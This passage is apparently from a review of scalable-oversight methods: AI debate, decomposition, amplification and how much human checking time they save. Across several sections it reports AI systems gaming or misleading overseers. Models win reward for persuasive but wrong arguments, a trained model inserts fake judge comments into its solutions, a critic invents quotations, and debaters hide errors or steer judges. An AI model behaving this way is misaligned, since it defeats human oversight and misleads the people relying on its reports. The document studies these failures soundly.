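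An AI system might also select evidence in its own favour. Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could be very persuasive. Their participants seemed fairly alert to it, but the researchers doubt people would notice it as easily in longer or more complex documents. A model trained on reviewers' approval could earn reward for excerpts that omit inconvenient qualifications, much as Wen and colleagues' models earned it for persuasive but wrong arguments. None of these studies tested excerpts from a model trained this way.

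The check-or-accept rule can be used to estimate how many errors checks would have to miss before excerpts did more harm than good. Suppose excerpts cut the average check from three minutes to one and a half. If checks still find 80% of errors, the reviewer checks 80% of the claims instead of 55% and catches 64% of the errors instead of 44%. If the excerpts hide some of the evidence and the reviewer doesn't realise it, the reviewer would still check 80% of the claims, but would catch fewer errors than without excerpts if those checks found less than 55% of the errors.

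| | Claims checked | Errors found in claims checked | All errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full documents | 55% | 80% | 44% |
| Excerpts that hide nothing | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Excerpts that hide some errors | 80% | 55% | 44% |
| Excerpts that hide half the errors | 80% | 40% | 32% |

With these invented numbers, excerpts would do more harm than good only if they hid almost a third of the errors that the reviewer would otherwise have found. But the total is a poor guide if the hidden errors are the serious ones. Excerpts help a reviewer notice a wrong number, which appears on the highlighted line, more than a missing qualification, which may change the meaning of the whole claim.

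Designers can reduce the risk without making people read everything. Alt and colleagues' ranked list keeps every sentence available, so a suspicious reader can keep reading. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study valued the list of the agent's assumptions, and one preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent could not find. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest that a future version of their interface could search for evidence on all sides of a claim before showing any. The reviewer would then rely on that search to find the age restriction, and could not easily tell if the search had missed it.

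## Does debate between AI systems make the judge's work cheaper?

An excerpt that leaves out the age restriction on the 12% figure would do less harm if a second AI system earned a reward for pointing the restriction out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases a training method on this idea. Two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each has an incentive to expose the other's errors.

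### Letting an opponent do the searching

Irving and colleagues give an example in which two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument and doesn't have to compare the beaches or the weather. If both debaters always make their best available reply, the line they follow is evidence about all the arguments they could have made.

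Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test for each kind of task. They expected human time to be scarce even with debate, and suggested using a reward model so that people would judge only some of the debates.

The opponent searches on the reviewer's behalf. It directs the reviewer to the line with the age restriction in the 60-page evaluation, which removes most of the effort of finding that line and much of the reading. The reviewer still has to judge what the line shows. In foraging terms, the challenge is a scent, a cue to where useful information may be, but the system that writes it is rewarded for being believed, whether or not there is an error.

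Irving and colleagues tested debate with an image classifier as the judge. Given six random pixels of a handwritten digit, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and neither could misreport a pixel. The honest program beat every possible lie on 88.9% of the images. The judge still received only six pixels, but the debaters had chosen more useful ones.

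The check-or-accept rule gives a rough idea of how much such help might be worth to the reviewer. When checks averaged ten minutes, the reviewer without an opponent spent ten minutes on the report and caught 17% of the errors. Suppose that two of the 40 claims are wrong, and an opponent challenges four claims, including both wrong ones. A challenged claim then has a 50% chance of being wrong, so a check is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 60 = 24 minutes instead of 2.4. The reviewer checks 91% of the challenged claims, spends about 28 minutes and catches 73% of the errors. Catching as many without the opponent would take about four hours and 40 minutes.

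These invented figures leave out the time spent reading the debate, and they hold only if the opponent is selective. If it challenged all 40 claims, the reviewer would learn nothing from a challenge, and each check would be worth 2.4 minutes again.

### How few steps a judge has to inspect

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure a judge's effort by "debate query complexity". This is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays well.

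Their main tool is cross-examination. Any calculation can be broken into a circuit of tiny steps called gates, each combining two bits by a simple rule such as AND. Suppose Alice says a circuit's output is 0 and Bob says it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, from the first to the last.
2. Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from the two values that feed into it.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, then the values Alice gave for the gate and its two inputs.
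4. If the gate breaks its rule, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

If Alice's own calculation ends in 1, she has contradicted herself, and Bob wins by naming the final gate. She cannot get from the true inputs to a false output without at least one faulty gate, so Bob can always name one when she is wrong. If she is right, every gate passes the check.

A circuit with 2²⁰ gates, which is about a million, needs 20 bits to number them. The judge therefore reads at most 20 + 3 = 23 bits, although Alice has written about a million. In general,

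debate query complexity ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3,

so doubling the size of the calculation adds one bit to the judge's reading. There is little room for improvement, because a problem whose answer depends on all *n* bits of its input requires at least log₂ *n*.

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers every problem that debate can settle efficiently:

PSPACE/poly = { *f* : debate query complexity of *f* ≤ O(log *n*) }.

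PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and "/poly" allows the computer some fixed advice for each input length. O(log *n*) means that the amount the judge reads grows no faster than a fixed multiple of log *n*. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's reasoning. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, and Bob names one faulty step.

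Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a problem with a million bits of input needs only about 20 queries, however complex it is. Their own formula can give a higher number. If the judge's reasoning would take *n*³ steps, for example, the bound is 63 queries, which is still very little to read.

Circuits follow exact rules, but the reviewer has to decide questions that depend on human judgement. An earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), lets the debate appeal to human judgements as it goes. Under certain assumptions, a fixed number of these judgements is enough to verify a calculation of any practical length. In the paper's example, an AI system writes a legal contract. Having experts read every contract in full during training would be far too expensive, but with this kind of debate a person would read only a small, fixed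 number of sentences, however long the contract was. The honest debater can also win with a reasonable amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Even when the number of human judgements needed is fixed, it can be large. When people's judgements vary, the judge has to estimate how often people would agree with a disputed step. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) restate the protocol with its constants in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. The judge draws 192 × ⌈150*K*⌉² × log 100 samples, where *K* measures how strongly the final answer responds to small shifts in judgement. Even if *K* is 1, settling one dispute takes millions of human judgements. Researchers seldom try to keep such numbers small in proofs like this, so a practical version might need far fewer, but we can't tell from the theorem how many.

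### Why a count of queries is not a count of minutes

Checking a gate takes a moment because everything relevant is in three bits. But a sentence in a contract may depend on a definition 50 pages earlier. A query about that sentence could require the judge to read both passages and much of the text between them, even though it counts as only one query in the theorems.

Irving and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with a proof thousands of pages long. One debater, Alice, says the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729, and the other, Bob, replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. The judge doesn't know most of the terms, so the debaters have to keep narrowing the dispute until they reach one inference simple enough to check. Even that inference may involve concepts that are new to the judge.

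The two possible errors in the 12% claim show how much queries can differ in the work they take to judge. The reviewer can confirm the age restriction from one line of the evaluation. An earlier fall in admissions takes longer to assess, because the reviewer has to look at several years of figures and decide whether the trend explains the later drop. Debate makes both errors quick to find, but the second is still a lot of work to judge.

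Some flawed arguments also have no single faulty step. A report might describe a dozen weak pieces of evidence correctly but wrongly conclude that together they show a programme works. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point so that an opponent can attack overconfidence, but they note that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

The 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues also requires the debaters to write out their reasoning in enough detail that people could judge it correct after long and careful study. The researchers call this requirement a limitation. The opponent must also be able to find the error. If both debaters are copies of a model that has overlooked the age restriction, neither will mention it.

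### Errors that nobody can locate

A dishonest debater can exploit its opponent's need to name the faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debater who splits a question into many smaller ones and answers them so that one answer is wrong but neither debater could feasibly work out which.

In the standard example, Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides its possible factors into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her statements is false. But the test doesn't reveal a factor, and finding one could take too long for any computer, leaving Bob unable to show the judge which statement is false.

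In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives a probability that each of Alice's smaller claims is true, instead of having to name the false statement. They then debate whether his probabilities are right. If Alice has hidden an error so well that nobody can find it, she can't show that Bob's estimates are wrong either. In the idealised case, with *q* smaller claims, each estimate is off by at most 1/*q*², so with 100 claims the errors add up to at most 1%.

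This protects the honest debater but may give a human judge a harder question. In cross-examination, the judge decides whether one step breaks a rule, but deciding whether 97% is too high a probability for some technical claim might require knowing the field well. The protocol is a theoretical result, and even if the right debater can win, people may not be able to answer such questions quickly.

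### Reading arguments or reading the evidence

The first experiments with human judges used a much simpler form of debate, and it did not help them. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. The workers could always open the story. In some rounds they also saw short passages that hired writers had selected to support each answer, and in others they saw both the passages and the writers' arguments.

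Workers took a median of 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with the passages and 57 with passages and arguments. They were most accurate with the passages and no arguments, so the gain in this experiment came from the passages, which are much like good citations. A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, because the writers in the earlier experiment had not replied to one another. Its 16 judges had up to five minutes for each judgement. When they had only a weak incentive to abstain if unsure, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and passages, and 72.2% when they also read both rounds of arguments, a difference that was not significant. In a pilot, these judges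 spent a median of 73 seconds on the first arguments and 56 seconds on the counter-arguments, which together is about as long as the median of 117 seconds they then spent with the story itself.

### Debates that continue until the judge has heard enough

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported better results after several changes. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal from the story. The debaters were skilled, and most were members of New York University's debate team. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

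For comparison, some judges heard from a single "consultant", who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The researchers also ran both formats with the language model GPT-4 in place of the human experts. They charged judges for their own time through the score

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who answered 50% at once would score −1.

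| | Correct verdicts | Average rounds | Characters written by the experts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | about 3,600 | −0.89 |
| Human consultant | 74% | 4.0 | about 4,000 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 78% | 3.8 | about 4,500 | −1.20 |
| AI consultant | 80% | 4.2 | about 3,900 | −1.16 |

Michael and colleagues describe human debates as 68% of the length of consultancies, but that figure counts rounds, and debaters wrote more in each round. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average length of a round suggests that judges had only about a tenth less text to read in debates. They saved more reading compared with the story itself. Sessions averaged about 1,000 words, a fifth of a typical story, and judges in human debates came within nine points of the best accuracy that the researchers thought possible. Human debate was the only format in which judges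 scored better than they would have by immediately answering 50%.

An opponent seems to make each claim more informative. Debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average, while consultants revealed 5.8%, yet judges learned more from the debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an opponent who knows the story fails to refute it. Consultants had nobody to contradict them, and those arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

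Judges in debates sometimes settled for an answer that seemed good enough. In a third of the mistaken verdicts, only about eight debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so neither debater could answer the point that had convinced them. Irving and colleagues had warned against stopping this early, because in the holiday example the judge would have been confident of a different answer after each reply. Michael and colleagues propose requiring another round in such cases, which would improve accuracy by making the judge read more.

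The experiment recorded rounds and text rather than minutes, and the judge could not look up the evidence. The reviewer with 40 claims can open the sources, so debate has to save time compared with checking them directly. The two studies by Parrish and colleagues, in which judges could open the story, found no such saving.

### Newer debates between AI systems

GPT-4 was a poor debater in Michael and colleagues' study, often repeating quotations and seldom answering its opponent's points. Later models have done better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, in which debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges who could not see the source text. Training the debaters to be more persuasive improved the results further. The evidence has been mixed when judges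 have the same information as the debaters.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared 448 debates with 448 consultancies in which people judged claims about COVID-19. People were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, especially if they already held mainstream views.

Carro and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as a debater before non-expert human judges. The debates concerned little-known scientific developments, such as research on mirror life, and each had six turns of up to 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, and the reading probably took them two or three minutes. Among people who heard from a single AI consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

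The comparison between the two groups is weaker than it looks. The debate group started well below chance and had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but the percentages imply that the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

More human time did not always improve accuracy. In another part of the study, small groups of judges discussed the debate for three to ten minutes after reading it, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Combining judges' separate verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%, but several people must read the debate to produce one verdict.

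An organisation could try to save human time by using a weaker AI system as the judge, but the results varied by model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall was not statistically significant.

Many of these experiments made each answer about equally likely to be right, but overseers more often deal with an AI system that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of simpler kinds of oversight, in which it was hard to give useful help to judges who knew that the AI was mostly correct.

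### Winning by style

Debaters are rewarded for convincing the judge, so they can also gain from anything persuasive but irrelevant. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 369 people, who each judged one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or introduce key information early.

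These changes moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models, so an arbitrary change of style would probably have less effect. They instructed the debaters to use these techniques and did not test whether debaters would learn them in training.

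Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, so the gap could come from speaking order or from the other two stories being harder.

More encouragingly, people who focused on physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is a correlation, and careful judges may simply be more likely to mention evidence. But it fits with the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, where passages from the story helped and arguments about them did not. A challenge that links to the line with the age restriction is likely to help the reviewer more than a well-written paragraph saying that the claim is misleading.

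### Training models by debate

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. If the judge checks little, training on its verdicts can teach a model to hide its errors. The Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent prevents this. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, it also saw a critique, and the critic earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The same model learned to write both the solutions and the critiques.

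The baseline model soon learned to exploit the judge (reward hacking), and its reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. For example, it inserted comments made to look like the judge's own, and eventually did so in almost every solution. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge itself received no training; it checked less because the solutions had changed.

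With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the right answer | 77.3% |

The gain in peak accuracy was only two points. The stability matters more, because developers without the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

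The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for longer text. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew long and the critic won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues write that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players. They limited critiques to 50–150 words, which kept the game balanced but could prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

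The critic also became less selective during training. At first it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out missing steps, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. When the researchers used a weaker judge that could not reason at length, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. A second reply from the solver made up for much of this judge's weakness, but gave the judge more text to assess.

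A critic like this would be much less useful to the reviewer than the one that challenged four claims and was right about two. If it challenged 20 of the 40 claims, including both wrong ones, a challenged claim would have a 10% chance of being wrong and a check would be worth 4.8 minutes. With checks averaging ten minutes, the reviewer would check 38% of the challenged claims and catch about 31% of the errors, compared with 17% without a critic and 73% with the more selective one. A reward that also penalised false challenges might keep the critic selective, but someone would have to determine which challenges were false.

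No people took part in this experiment, so it does not directly measure how much time a human judge would need. The judge also had a harder task than a judge in cross-examination, because it had to decide whether the final answer was right. An answer can be right even if the working contains a flaw, so the judge sometimes had to solve the problem itself.

How much debate helps also depends on the critic's ability. Kenton and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) for the finding that, without training, debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The same paper describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen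 system became stronger.

### Steering the judge without lying

A debate can end in the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Suppose two debaters dispute whether the programme cut admissions by 12%, and the honest one could win with any of several facts. It might choose facts that make the programme look wasteful or promising. The judge would reach the correct verdict on the 12% either way, but the choice of facts might change their opinion on whether to renew the funding.

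Holland and colleagues analyse this freedom in the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. At each step, a debater reports a probability, and the judge rejects it after a challenge only if it differs from the judge's own estimate by more than a set margin. The debater can therefore shift every report slightly in one direction without losing. Each shift carries very little information about a matter unrelated to the question, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so a long debate could convey a good deal to the judge.

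This mathematical model measures how much information the debate conveys, not how far a person's beliefs would move. Experiments on framing in debates between honest AI systems would have to measure the change in beliefs. The model also assumes a debater that has an aim besides winning. An opponent has little reason to object to the choice of facts, because they are all true and the verdict is correct.

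As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the opponent look for small deviations that persist over several rounds, which a check on any one round would miss. This requires no extra sampling from the debaters in each round, but it gives the judge more to check.

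## Does splitting a task into parts make it cheaper to check?

In a debate, an opponent picks out one disputed part for the judge to inspect. With decomposition, people or AI systems do or check each part of a task separately. For the claim about the 12% fall in hospital admissions, the reviewer could ask whether the evaluation gives that figure, whether it covers all patients, and whether the fall began only after the programme started. Each question is easier than deciding whether the whole claim is true, but there are three of them, and someone has to combine the answers.

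### Building up from easier questions

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification, a training method for questions that nobody can judge directly.

1. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
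4. The model learns to give that answer in one step, and its improved copies then help with harder questions.

One of their test problems amounts to working out where a card ends up after 16 repeats of the same shuffle. The subquestions are where the card is after eight shuffles, and where a card starting from that position ends up after eight more. A model that can handle eight shuffles can answer both, and so learns to handle 16.

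In these experiments, a short program did the splitting instead of a person. Training used the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. That is far less expert input, but the problems came with exact rules for splitting them. Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can split real tasks. They also require only that working with copies of the model helps "at all", however inefficiently. That is enough to improve a model, but a split that improves the answer could still take the overseer more time.

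*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to evaluation, in a method called recursive reward modelling. Developers train assistants on simpler tasks, then use them to help a person evaluate a more capable system. For an AI-written fantasy novel, assistants might summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, so the person does not have to read the whole book. At each stage the person does a smaller share of the evaluation.

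The list of parts has to be complete, because training can push any aspect it omits in an undesirable direction. If nobody asks which patients the 12% covers, a model loses no reward by leaving out the age restriction. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list and another look for omissions. They leave open whether the assistants' mistakes grow from one stage to the next.

### How long it took to judge summaries of books

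In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran an early large test of splitting a task into parts at OpenAI. Software divided each book into about 200 passages of about 600 tokens each. A model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two model summaries, at different levels of this process.

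People took more than 12 hours on average to read a full book and over an hour more to write a summary, which together is more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. For a single passage, it takes an estimated 2.5 minutes to read the text, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries.

The fifty-fold saving applies to each task rather than to the whole book. Reading a passage and comparing two summaries takes four minutes, so covering all 200 passages would take more than 13 hours, about as long as reading the book and summarising it. Splitting saved time because people judged only a sample of the parts and relied on the model's summaries for the rest.

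In Wu and colleagues' study, whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than summaries of individual parts because mistakes at each level carried upwards. Evaluators compared a higher-level summary only with the summaries it was based on, so they could approve a faithful summary of a mistaken one. The researchers think letting evaluators consult the original text might have helped.

The model also lacked context when it summarized single passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Themes that build up through many small details can disappear, because each detail is too minor for a chapter summary. But a reader who doubts an isolated fact in the final summary can trace it back through the levels to the original passage,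 which makes the evidence easier to find.

### What splitting adds to the work

In foraging terms, splitting turns one large patch into several smaller ones, each with a clearer target. A clearer target might particularly help a satisficer. A satisficer who would accept the 12% claim after seeing the figure in a press release has to keep looking if asked which patients it covers. This is an inference from the theory, and the book experiment did not test it.

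The extra work is easiest to see when different people check the parts. Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to reach the evaluation and one minute to answer each of the three questions about the 12%. A single reviewer needs four minutes. Three reviewers with one question each need two minutes each, and someone then needs perhaps a minute to combine their answers. Splitting the work produces a result in three minutes instead of four, but uses seven minutes of staff time. If the evaluation takes five minutes to reach, one reviewer needs eight minutes, while the divided work uses 19 minutes of staff time.

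One person who answers all three questions in a single sitting avoids most of this, but still has to find their place and reread after an interruption. Splitting therefore saves human time mainly when people can skip some parts or hand them to software. For example, a program could confirm that the table contains the number 12, leaving the reviewer with the other two questions.

### How small error rates add up

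Suppose a report has 20 parts and the reviewer judges each one correctly 97% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of judging all 20 correctly is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

To be right about the whole report 95% of the time, the reviewer would have to be right about each part 99.7% of the time.

The consequences depend on how the reviewer combines the verdicts. *Reasoning-CV* (2025), a paper on automated fact-checking, describes a rule that accepts a claim only if every part of it holds:

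V = v₁ ∧ v₂ ∧ … ∧ vₚ.

Under this rule, the reviewer would reject 46% of reports that contain no errors. A report with one wrong part would pass less than 2% of the time, because the reviewer would have to miss that error and raise no false alarms about the other 19 parts.

Checking rejected parts a second time would correct most false alarms. An error-free report has only 0.6 rejected parts on average, so this takes little time. If the second check is also right 97% of the time, independently of the first, the share of error-free reports rejected falls from 46% to about 2%. But the chance of catching a single wrong part also falls, from 97% to 94%. In practice the gain would be smaller, since a reviewer who misreads a table once may well misread it again.

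*Reasoning-CV* notes that automated splitting sometimes produces unclear or inconsistent parts, in which case even a perfect check of those parts doesn't show whether the original task was done correctly.

### Many small checks or one large one

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a person who has a fixed amount of effort to spend on reviewing an AI system's claim. The person can make one check of the whole or several smaller checks, and rejects the claim if any check fails. Three probabilities describe each check:

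- *q* is the highest chance that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out properly.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out properly.
- *a* is the lowest chance that an honest AI system gives an answer good enough to pass.

If all *n* checks are alike, then

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (ac)ⁿ.

Both limits fall as *n* rises. With too few checks, false claims get through, and with too many, true claims fail by accident.

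The person's reliability depends on effort *e*, expertise *ξ* and cognitive load *ℓ*, which is how much they must read and keep in mind:

c = f(e, ξ) × exp(−ℓ / r(ξ)).

Here *f* rises with effort and expertise, and *r* rises with expertise. Splitting a fixed budget across checks leaves less effort for each one, which lowers *c*, but each check also has a smaller load, which raises *c*.

The main example is checking a claimed product of two matrices (grids of numbers). The person can redo the full multiplication, which is exact but takes a lot of work. Or they can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of numbers and see whether the results match. Each test exposes a wrong product at least half the time. The aim is to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

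| | One full multiplication | Five small tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of carrying out each check properly | 93.8% | about 99.1% |
| False claims accepted, at most | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| True claims accepted, at least | 93.8% | 91.1% |
| Guaranteed to meet both targets | No | Yes |

The small tests work better here only because the model assumes they are far less demanding than the full multiplication. Each must be about 98.9% reliable to meet the targets, while the full multiplication needs only 95%. If the full multiplication had half the assumed load, the person checking it would accept at most 3.4% of false claims and at least 96.6% of true ones, and would not need to split the work. More expertise can remove the advantage of splitting in the same way. Splitting is also worse when the parts need so much shared context that each is nearly as demanding as the whole.

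Whether splitting helps also depends on how much of the claim each small check covers. Every matrix test covers the whole product. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, an organiser reviews a conference schedule by drawing one requirement at random each time, such as that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap. If the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, the organiser needs 299 random draws to reduce the chance of missing the conflict to 5%, even with perfect checking, and would do better to go through all 100 in order. The 40-claim report resembles the schedule, since confirming a date reveals little about the admissions figure.

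These comparisons use assumed loads and reliabilities. The paper's simulations used AI systems in both roles, so they did not measure human checkers.

### Judges who see only one step

*Evaluating arguments one step at a time*, by the research organisation Ought (2020), describes an experiment in which people checked arguments about film reviews. An expert read a film review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built an argument for the claim from subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The method accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely enough.

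With settings chosen afterwards so that it would rarely accept false claims, the method accepted one of 25 false claims but only 10 of 24 true ones. We would expect this strictness from the arithmetic of combining parts. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and other reasonable settings lowered overall accuracy from 69% to 59% or 55%, not far above chance.

The method was also labour-intensive. It used about 32 judgements per claim, for reviews of around 5,000 characters that one person could read in a few minutes. Ought wanted to test the principle before applying it to texts too long for one reader. It deliberately collected several judgements per step, so 32 overstates what a working system would need, but even with one judgement per step, each claim would have taken about four.

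Judges were poor at noticing what was missing. Under one setting the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it had spread, but the reviewer was pleased by its artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could use only quotations, and no quotation showed that the link between the two was missing. Separate checks could miss an omitted age restriction in much the same way.

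### Do people check better when the steps are separate?

Newer experiments have tested how the layout of an AI system's reasoning affects the people who check it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 students each to judge ten solutions to school mathematics problems. Every student saw step-by-step reasoning in one of four displays.

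| Display | Verdict correct | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The gains in accuracy were significant, but the differences in time between pairs of displays were not. Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored 90% for accuracy. Students' ability to identify the wrong step is therefore the better measure, and it improved most. The new displays also added colour coding and a summary of the problem, so separating the steps may account for only part of the improvement.

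Splitting the reasoning itself gave less encouraging results. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed solutions in six formats to 50 people.

| Format | False alarms on correct solutions | Wrong step identified | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Ordered subproblems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| Plan, then solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |

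Participants most often chose the subproblem format as best for critical evaluation, but it produced the most false alarms. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the false-alarm rates probably represent two mistakes in about 26 judgements for plain steps and five in about 24 for subproblems. That difference could easily be due to chance. The plan format's poor result for identifying errors is harder to dismiss, although the researchers planted different errors in different formats.

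When people save time on checking, they may also become more trusting. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link facts in a question to the steps that use them. With the highlights, people took an average of 47 seconds to check an answer instead of 62, but they were more likely to accept it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, however, retrieved passages made people rely on the AI less, and people still checked faster with the passages than with the whole document.

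Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklist for web agents, which splits a task into requirements, also helped people recognise wrong answers but slowed them down. Across these studies, there is stronger evidence that separate parts help people find errors than that they save time. Most of the material in these studies fit on a screen or two. A change to a large program can depend on code in many other files, so a reviewer who sees one part at a time may lose more context than these participants did.

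### When the parts share a mistake

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a harder case, in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe and people combine the results into an overall assessment. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

Some parts of the assessment still require judgement. For example, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Splitting the assessment separates this question from the rest but does not make it easier to answer. The same is true of the reviewer's question about whether the programme caused the fall in admissions.

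The parts can also be wrong for the same reason. Ten papers might each conclude that a system is safe while relying on the same mistaken theory of how such systems behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading, and that an unsafe system would pass only if all ten were. If the papers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if the papers share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten would be misleading if it were, that chance is at least 5%.

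AI agents with the same training are likely to make similar mistakes, and people reviewing papers may share blind spots too. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain judgements that depend on one another. An agent could simplify the task by picking out a few key papers, but people would then have to trust its choice.

The reviewer's report could have the same weakness. Ten of its claims might all use admissions data from hospitals that changed how they counted patients halfway through the programme. Each claim would match its source, so checking them separately would find nothing wrong.

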